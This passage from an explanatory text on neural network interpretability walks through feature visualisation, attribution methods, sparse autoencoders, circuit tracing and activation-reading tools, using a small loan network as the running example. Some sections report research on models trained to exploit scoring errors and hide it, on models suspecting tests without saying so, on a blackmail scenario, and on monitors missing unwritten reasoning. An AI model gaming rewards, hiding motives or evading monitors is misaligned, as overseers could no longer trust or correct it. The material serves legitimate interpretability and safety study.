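as large as possible. Here a(x) is the unit's activation, and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking inputs, which mostly came later. The program starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which gives, for each input number, how fast the activation would rise if that number went up slightly. It then takes a small step in that direction,

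x ← x + η × (gradient at x)

where η is the step size, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this with training, which also follows gradients but changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

On the loan network, suppose the program starts from an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3 and moves in steps of 0.1. The gradient of h1 is 1 for income and −1 for debt, so each step adds 0.1 to income and subtracts 0.1 from debt. After five steps the program has reached the limits, an income of 1 and a debt of 0. The same starting point fails for h2, because the surplus is only 0.2. At that surplus h2 is flat at zero, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. If the program starts from Applicant A's figures instead, it can move on h2, and it also ends at an income of 1 and a debt of 0.

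The two units therefore get the same picture, although h1 raises the score and h2 lowers it. Activation maximisation shows what activates a unit, but not how the rest of the network uses that activation.

### Why unpenalised images look like noise

Without a penalty, activation maximisation on an image network usually produces fine, meaningless texture to which the unit responds strongly. Olah and colleagues studied the problem on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). An image has many thousands of numbers, and because a(x) doesn't depend on whether the image looks like a photograph, a program can raise it by nudging all of them in patterns that no camera would record. Some of the noise also comes from layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones, which give some pixels larger gradients than others in a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues acknowledged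 that they did not fully understand the effect.

Blurring the image at every step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes the noise but also weakens real edges. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced another remedy in 2015, which was to shift the image by a small random amount before each step. A fine pattern that works only in exact alignment loses its effect when it moves, but an ear is still recognisable after moving two pixels. Programs often combine these remedies. The procedure in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) runs for 20 rounds. Each round randomly rescales, shifts and blurs the image, takes one step, and cuts off any brightness outside the allowed range.

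The most realistic pictures come from searching only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) compared seven methods and found that this one gave the most natural colours. But Olah and colleagues pointed out that it may then be unclear what in the picture came from the unit and what came from the second network.

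A single picture can also show too little of what a unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet unit, the computed image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then added a term that favoured producing several different images. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

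Similarly, when the program maximises the loan network's score, gradient ascent stops at the first applicant it reaches with a surplus of 0.5 or more, because all such applicants get the top score of 0.5. If it starts from an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.3, it stops at an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.1.

### Gradients for a single decision

An applicant usually wants to know the reasons for one decision rather than what a unit in the network detects. Attribution methods address this by estimating how much each input contributed to the decision. Shapley values require averages over many possible applicants, but other attribution methods mostly use the network's own weights and activations.

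The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output. Both units are on for applicant A, so raising income slightly would raise h1 and h2 equally and leave the score unchanged. The gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 for income and −1 + 1 = 0 for debt. If the gradient measured importance, neither figure would have mattered to A's approval, which is absurd. B's gradient is also zero for both inputs, because both units are off, so the gradient is the same for both applicants even though the lender approved A and refused B.

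The calculation is correct, but it only measures the effect of a small change. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from dividing up the output itself, which they prefer.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each unit among whatever fed into that unit. If unit j has received relevance Rⱼ, input i to that unit gets

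Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (sum of z over all inputs to j)

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of i times the weight connecting it to j. The relevance of i is the total of what it gets from all the units it feeds. Each division preserves the total, so the final scores add up to the output.

For A, the output of 0.5 is the sum of 0.8 from h1 and −0.3 from h2, so these are the relevances of the two units. Income contributed 0.9 to h1 and debt contributed −0.1. These add up to h1's relevance of 0.8, so income gets 0.9 and debt gets −0.1. Income and debt contributed to h2 in the same proportions, so of the −0.3, income gets −0.3 × 0.9/0.8 = −0.3375 and debt gets 0.0375. In total, income has a relevance of 0.5625 and debt has −0.0625, which add up to 0.5.

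When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the scores become very large. A common variant prevents this by adding a small number to the sum. Another divides relevance only among positive contributions, so A's income gets the full 0.5 and debt gets nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different systems and for different layers of one network, so a report on a decision should state which rule produced the scores.

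### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method that keeps the gradient but doesn't depend on its value at a single point. The user picks a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution to input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

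where f is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice a program takes a number of points on the line and averages the gradients there.

The baseline for A is no income and no debt. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to A, income is 0.9α, debt is 0.1α and the surplus is 0.8α. Until the surplus reaches 0.5, at α = 0.625, only h1 is on, and the gradient is 1 for income and −1 for debt. After that, both gradients are zero. The attribution is therefore 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625 for income and 0.1 × (−0.625) = −0.0625 for debt.

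These scores match the earlier ones because this network uses income and debt only through their difference, so both methods credit A's figures in the ratio 0.9 to −0.1 and make the credits add up to 0.5. On other networks the two methods can differ, because relevance propagation depends on how the calculation is written. If a network simply adds A's two figures, 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, both methods give credits of 0.9 and 0.1. If another network computes the same sum but first adds 1 to income and subtracts it again at the end, the contributions become 1.9 and 0.1, so relevance propagation gives income 0.95 and debt 0.05. Integrated gradients still gives 0.9 and 0.1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same thing get the same credits, among the conditions that together single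 out integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each such result also fixes the type of attribution and the straight path in advance.

The attributions depend heavily on the baseline, because they always add up to f(x) − f(x′) and so explain only a difference from it. If the baseline is no income and no debt, B's surplus is never positive along the path, so both attributions are zero and B learns nothing. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, who scores 0.5, B's income gets −0.31 and B's debt gets −0.19. That is a reasonable account of why B did worse than an ideal applicant. A lender that wanted to disclose as little as possible could pick the first baseline.

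### The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to compare two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network already trained on a larger collection, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were very accurate on categories such as "horse", so a user who saw only their test results would have had no reason to distrust either.

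The researchers coloured each pixel by its relevance to make a heatmap. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the neural network's heatmap was brightest on them. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the bottom left corner, where a small line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive to horse pictures. Nobody had noticed, since people rarely look through thousands of training images. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag to identify horses worked on them too.

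A heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was using a tag on the photographs to identify horses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images to check. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident that the image showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap. The researchers named such shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

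Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps. It sorted the classifier's horse pictures into four groups: horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings of riding. When applied to the neural network, the program found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the borders of the others had been filled in automatically. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had come to rely on it. A different neural network, trained on the same photographs for *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), gave the tag high relevance in a picture of a horse.

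### Why one unit often serves several features

A heatmap of a loan application or a prompt shows which figures or words affected the output, but not what features the network computed from them. To find those features, researchers need to interpret the units between the input and the output, which often respond to more than one kind of thing. One GoogLeNet unit responded to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic and have found many in language models.

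The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose a single activation h has to carry two features, f1 and f2, which are never negative. The network can store

h = f1 − f2

and read them back as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If f1 is 1 and f2 is 0, both readings are right. If both are 1, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is present in one input in 100, independently, they coincide only once in 10,000 inputs, and sharing costs very little. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as two such features become rarer, a readout using max recovers almost all their variation, while one that only multiplies and adds always misses at least half.

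A unit can also mix features even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. If one unit holds f1 + f2 and another holds f1 − f2, both respond to both features, but half their sum is f1. In either case, the remedy is to look for features as directions, which are combinations of many units in fixed proportions, instead of looking for them in single units.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

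A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. An engineer first runs the language model on a large amount of text and saves the activations of one layer as a list of numbers x for each token. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D, written Dₖ, is the direction that belongs to feature k. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this loss as small as possible on average:

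‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum over k of fₖ × ‖Dₖ‖)

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty for using features, so training favours descriptions in which only a few features are above zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for having fewer features above zero. Multiplying by ‖Dₖ‖, the length of the direction, stops training from avoiding the penalty by shrinking every feature value and lengthening its direction to match. Training finds the features without anyone specifying them in advance.

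In the loan network, A's activations are (0.8, 0.3). An autoencoder could rewrite them as

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 1)

The first feature is the surplus up to the cap, which is also the score. The second is the surplus beyond the cap, which raises h1 and h2 equally and so has no effect on the score. These two features explain the decision better than h1 and h2 do. Their penalty is also smaller, about 0.92 (before multiplying by λ) against 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for the original units. However, 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 0.5) rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about 0.87, and its second feature is harder to put into words. Minimizing the loss favors a description with a small penalty, which need not be the one that best explains the output.

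### Labelling the features

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or another language model proposes a description. This method has the same weakness as looking at the photographs that activate a unit: the examples can share several properties, so the description may name the wrong one. A description is better supported if it also predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

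Researchers also label some features by their effect on the output, such as a feature that makes a particular word more likely. They can test such a label by changing the feature's value and seeing what the model writes. In 2024 Anthropic increased the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to the resulting model, which brought up the bridge in its answers. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison describes the company's 2025 work as the follow-up to this "Golden Gate Claude".

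### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the steps are difficult to trace with autoencoder features because each feature usually combines a very large number of units, each with its own max or similar step to account for. They used transcoders instead. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's calculation.

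Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer model. Their loss again had a reconstruction part and a charge for active features. With the largest set substituted into the small model, the most likely next token was the same as the original's for only half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore make a corrected copy of the model:

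1. Replace the units with transcoder features in every layer that has them.
2. Add back, as a separate error term, whatever the transcoders got wrong on this prompt.
3. Fix the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to keep activations in range.

The copy gives exactly the original output for this prompt, and the influence of one feature on a later one is now a simple product. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

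(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total before the final threshold. The loan network needs no transcoder. In A's graph, an arrow of 0.8 runs from h1 to the score and one of −0.3 from h2, so the graph shows the opposite roles that activation maximisation missed.

A real graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it. This typically removes nine in ten nodes, including features, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and people group similar ones by hand.

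Ameisen and colleagues' main example is a prompt that names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and opens a bracket with the letter N. The model continues with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These lead to a feature for writing "DAG", and then to the answer. Features for being inside an acronym that begins with N add support. The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the model directs its attention, which the method holds fixed and so can't explain. They check graphs by altering features in the original model and comparing the effects with the arrows.

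Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models that anyone can download. Other researchers have since extended it to a model that reads images as well as text, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), and to image generators, in *DifFRACT* (2026).

### From activations to sentences

Reading a graph takes expert time. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model receives an activation and writes a description z. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation h. Training reduces the error

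‖h − (activation rebuilt from z)‖²

so a description counts as good if it contains enough to recover the original numbers. The descriptions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Nothing in this loss requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised them for drifting too far.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original languages. But the descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

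The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that uses an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, for the backward step.

Two of the largest research groups have scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from reverse-engineering whole models to working on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

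### The case for going back to single units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on single units too early. He helped find the early example that convinced many people of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, because no later unit uses that combination. He says faults in GoogLeNet's design produced many of its mixed units, and that almost every unit in the last layer becomes easy to interpret once engineers fix those faults. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of units have one main job when strongly active in a given direction. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7 percent of units interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis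 and warns that such percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested part of this on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of unit activations in its specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. They described each unit by the text that activates it, what drives it and how later units use it. Including the later use matters for a unit like h2, because the label "responds to a surplus above 0.5" is correct but omits the unit's effect on the score. Given such descriptions, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a unit would be strongly active in a passage. The test was fairly easy, however, because the comparison passages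 were random text, and most random passages look nothing like the ones that activate a given unit.

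## How far can these pictures and feature lists be trusted?

The loan network's unit h2 is easy to mislabel, but with only two units, a reader can easily spot the mistake. Nobody can work through all the formulas in a large network, so researchers test pictures and labels by experiment.

### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it has learned, so a heatmap that shows what the network has learned should change too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this into a test of attribution methods. Its simplest case was a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new explanation. In larger networks, the researchers randomised the layers one after another until nothing learned was left, or randomised only one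 layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A second test used a network trained on photographs with shuffled labels.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as popular methods that failed. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it. Their heatmaps hardly depended on the weights or the labels and mostly traced outlines, which an edge-finding program can do without any network. Someone shown a crisp outline of a bird would probably still have rated the explanation highly.

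*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods using the unmodified gradient respond to random weights. For integrated gradients on an image classifier, randomizing the last layer was enough to make the ranking of pixels almost unrelated to the original. The change may be hard to see, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright object can remain visible whatever the weights are.

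*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the test, finding that its outcome depends on the images and the task. The study used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object each network was trained to name and gave a different map for a randomized network. In an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, a good heatmap and an outline of the object may look much the same, so the original test could have failed a method for the wrong reason.

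Passing is also weak evidence. A method that gave every applicant the network's first weight as their explanation would pass, because that weight changes when the network does.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit in an image classifier. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 percent of the time when the examples were feature visualisations, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 92 percent of the time when the examples were real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Participants were also faster and more confident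 with the photographs. The result held for experts and lay people, and for units picked by hand or at random.

This is good evidence that computed images are informative and that plain photographs are more so. It doesn't show that participants understood the unit. Someone who thinks a dog-detecting unit detects grass will still choose correctly if the new photograph shows a dog on a lawn. The new photographs were also extreme cases, whereas most inputs activate a unit only moderately.

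Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated this kind of task on nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old, even when the networks were larger and more accurate.

### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network's maker can choose what the visualisations look like. The researchers added a small circuit that tells photographs from computed images. The altered unit worked normally on photographs, but on computed images it responded to whatever pattern the researchers had chosen, so activation maximisation found that pattern.

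The lender could do the same. Suppose no real applicant has a debt above 0.95, and an engineer adds 100 × max(0, d − 0.95) to h1. The new term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But if activation maximisation tries enough starting points and keeps the best result, it now ends at a debt of 1, where the activation is 5, compared with the old maximum of 1. The picture for h1, which detects surplus income, now shows a person with the largest possible debt.

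A verifier would catch this trick. Nobody whose debt exceeds their income should get a loan, and that rule covers every possible application. An applicant with no income and a debt of 1 now scores 5 and is approved, which breaks the rule.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks that nobody had tampered with, and found that these process computed images and photographs along rather different paths through their layers. This is more worrying than deliberate fraud, since it affects honest researchers too. They then proved that visualisation alone can reliably reveal what a unit does only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. This is because finding a function's maximum tells you about only one point, and without further assumptions the function could do anything elsewhere.

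### Interpretable features in models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained the autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. A program then labelled the features and scored how well each label predicted where its feature was active. The scores were similar to those for trained models.

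An autoencoder can get a good labelling score even on a random model, because the model still turns each word into its own pattern of activations. The autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "dog", and the label "dog" will be correct. But the feature comes from the text and reflects nothing the model has learned, so a good labelling score cannot show that a feature matters to the model's calculations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model, and these partly random versions scored nearly as well as properly trained ones on the usual measures.

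Autoencoders also gave discouraging results on practical tasks. They are usually compared with a probe, a weighted sum of activations that an engineer fits to labelled examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder features, and in March 2025 the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, under conditions meant to favour autoencoders, such as few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

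Defenders of autoencoders answer that these tasks test the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued that autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of it. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a loan network has learned a proxy for ethnicity cannot train a probe for it, but might notice it in a list of features.

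The reply seems right in principle, though the evidence from audits is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a model deliberately trained to exploit errors in the program that scores its answers, and to hide that it did so. One of the model's habits was adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the hidden motive that linked the habits, and it did not reliably help the auditor succeed. An earlier team succeeded with autoencoders, but trained them on data that included the planted documents about those scoring errors.

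Attribution graphs also have a low success rate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic researchers who developed them estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

### Switching features off

A stronger check, called a causal intervention, is to change a feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as you would expect from the feature's label. This is like pasting the copyright tag onto the Ferrari, except that the researcher edits activations instead of the input.

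An autoencoder could rewrite Applicant A's activations, (0.8, 0.3), as 0.5 of a feature labelled "surplus up to the cap" and 0.3 of a feature labelled "surplus beyond the cap". If the labels are right, only the first feature should affect the score.

| Switched off for A | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | approved |
| feature "surplus up to the cap" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | refused |
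| feature "surplus beyond the cap" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | approved |
| unit h1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | refused |
| unit h2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | approved |

Both predictions hold, so the labels have causal support. The last row also shows a problem with calling h2 a penalty for being well off. Removing h2 raises A's score, as expected under that label, but changes no decision.

The table also shows a weakness of the method. Only the edit in the third row leaves activations that a real applicant could produce. No applicant has h1 at 0 and h2 at 0.3, for instance. In a large network, later layers may react strangely to a combination they have never received, and a researcher could mistake that reaction for the feature's normal effect. Making a comparison edit of the same size that should have no effect helps researchers avoid this mistake.

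*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with such a control. The researchers took 512 prompts on which GPT-2 preferred one form of a verb, and replaced the values of five features with those from a prompt that called for the other form. An edit succeeded if it made GPT-2 switch forms and the same edit with values from a control prompt did not. With a standard autoencoder, the success rate was 0 percent, the same as for random features. Two corrected autoencoders, one of which lets the largest direction of variation bypass it, averaged 9 and 7 percent. The bypass version's result ranged from 2 to 15 percent across training runs with different random starting points.

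The features may still have had something to do with verbs, even though the rate was zero. Five features may be too few, and the edit left in place everything the autoencoder had failed to capture. But anyone relying on the labels alone would have expected a much higher rate.

Interventions have worked better in other experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activation at the end of the first line, and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description to mention a mouse and cheese instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". But the edited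 description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single position in the prompt. The edit contained no number, but odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random change.

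Single units can also be used to steer models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by what activates them and what they add to the output, and steered models with them about as well as trained methods do. The units detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Models that answer questions about activations

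Natural language autoencoders belong to a wider family of tools that turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the user seems to be a doctor. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained theirs on several tasks for which the right answer is known:

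- answering questions about the instructions the model had been given,
- sorting texts into categories,
- predicting the words that came just before or after the activations.

More training data and more varied tasks both helped the oracles with kinds of question they had not met in training.

An oracle can be right for the wrong reason, because activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding text. It may reconstruct that text and then answer as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound, and also lists invented content and vagueness among the tool's faults. A question can prompt an oracle to invent content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracle and asked it about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. It replied with a theory about why users find a certain brand name memorable.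 Rewording a question could raise or lower such oracles' scores by 10 percent.

Natural language autoencoders receive no question that could hint at an answer, but their descriptions still contain made-up details. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation. A false detail on the right theme can help, and an irrelevant one may do little harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring words were more reliable, so they read the descriptions for themes. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too irregular to show whether a single claim was true.

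They also checked whether the descriptions carried a private code between the two halves of the tool. If so, rewording the descriptions should have ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little damage.

Auditors want claims about the model's internal state, but these usually can't be checked against anything, whereas claims about the text can be checked against the text. Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 percent (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic generally lowered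 the rate, as it should if the tool detects something real. But the percentages aren't estimates of how often a model suspects a test. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the tool found fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own text contained.

More training does not always fix these faults. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several abilities during training, and all improved early on. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique a model had used on a maths problem, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Repeating the original text is a good way to rebuild an activation, so training may favour repetition over the information an auditor needs. Adding a separate reward for true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout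 training made them vague.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes invented details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training, while the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes judging a description by the whole range of activations that fit it instead of by one reconstruction, which curbed the increase in three families of open models.

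### Do the tools help explain a decision?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the test closest to applicant B's situation. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake.

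A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether an edit would change a particular behaviour. In some runs it saw only the conversation, and in others it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Over 1,294 questions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. Depending on the tool and settings, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with other predictor models and with a second target model.

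The tools did change some predictions, but the misleading answers cancelled out the useful ones. Their output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For example, B can't tell from a list that includes "low income" and "refusal" whether one led to the other. On questions where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

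This result seems at odds with the tools' success in audits. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from the models audited. Training a model to keep a secret puts something unusual into its activations that an auditor can look for, often a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In everyday behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, among many other things. Their experiment also didn't let the tools change anything inside the model, so it isn't evidence against interventions. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would have scored.

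Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the tools contribute to discoveries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published four cases in which descriptions of activations pointed to the cause of a behaviour, such as the replies in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The tool may still have helped investigators decide which guess to pursue.

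For a decision like B's, the lender can more easily change the income figure and run the network again. Tools that read activations are most needed when no such test is possible, for example when investigators want to know whether a model was trying to avoid detection. In those cases, however, nobody can check whether the tools' results are correct.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would favour work likely to affect safety immediately or within 18 months over its older aim of explaining models completely. Part of the reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible steps, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents,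 including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems, to find out what the model had been responding to when it acted.

Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions with no known answer in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results.

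## How can an algorithm explain its own decision?

Researchers produce heatmaps and feature labels by examining a finished network from outside, but engineers can also design a system to explain its own decisions. The more closely the design ties the explanation to the calculation, the more people can trust it. At one extreme the explanation is the calculation itself, while at the other a program writes the explanation separately and nothing forces it to match the cause of the decision.

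### Printing the rules

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on infections using rules supplied by medical experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a staining test), there is strong evidence that it is Neisseria, rated 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certain.

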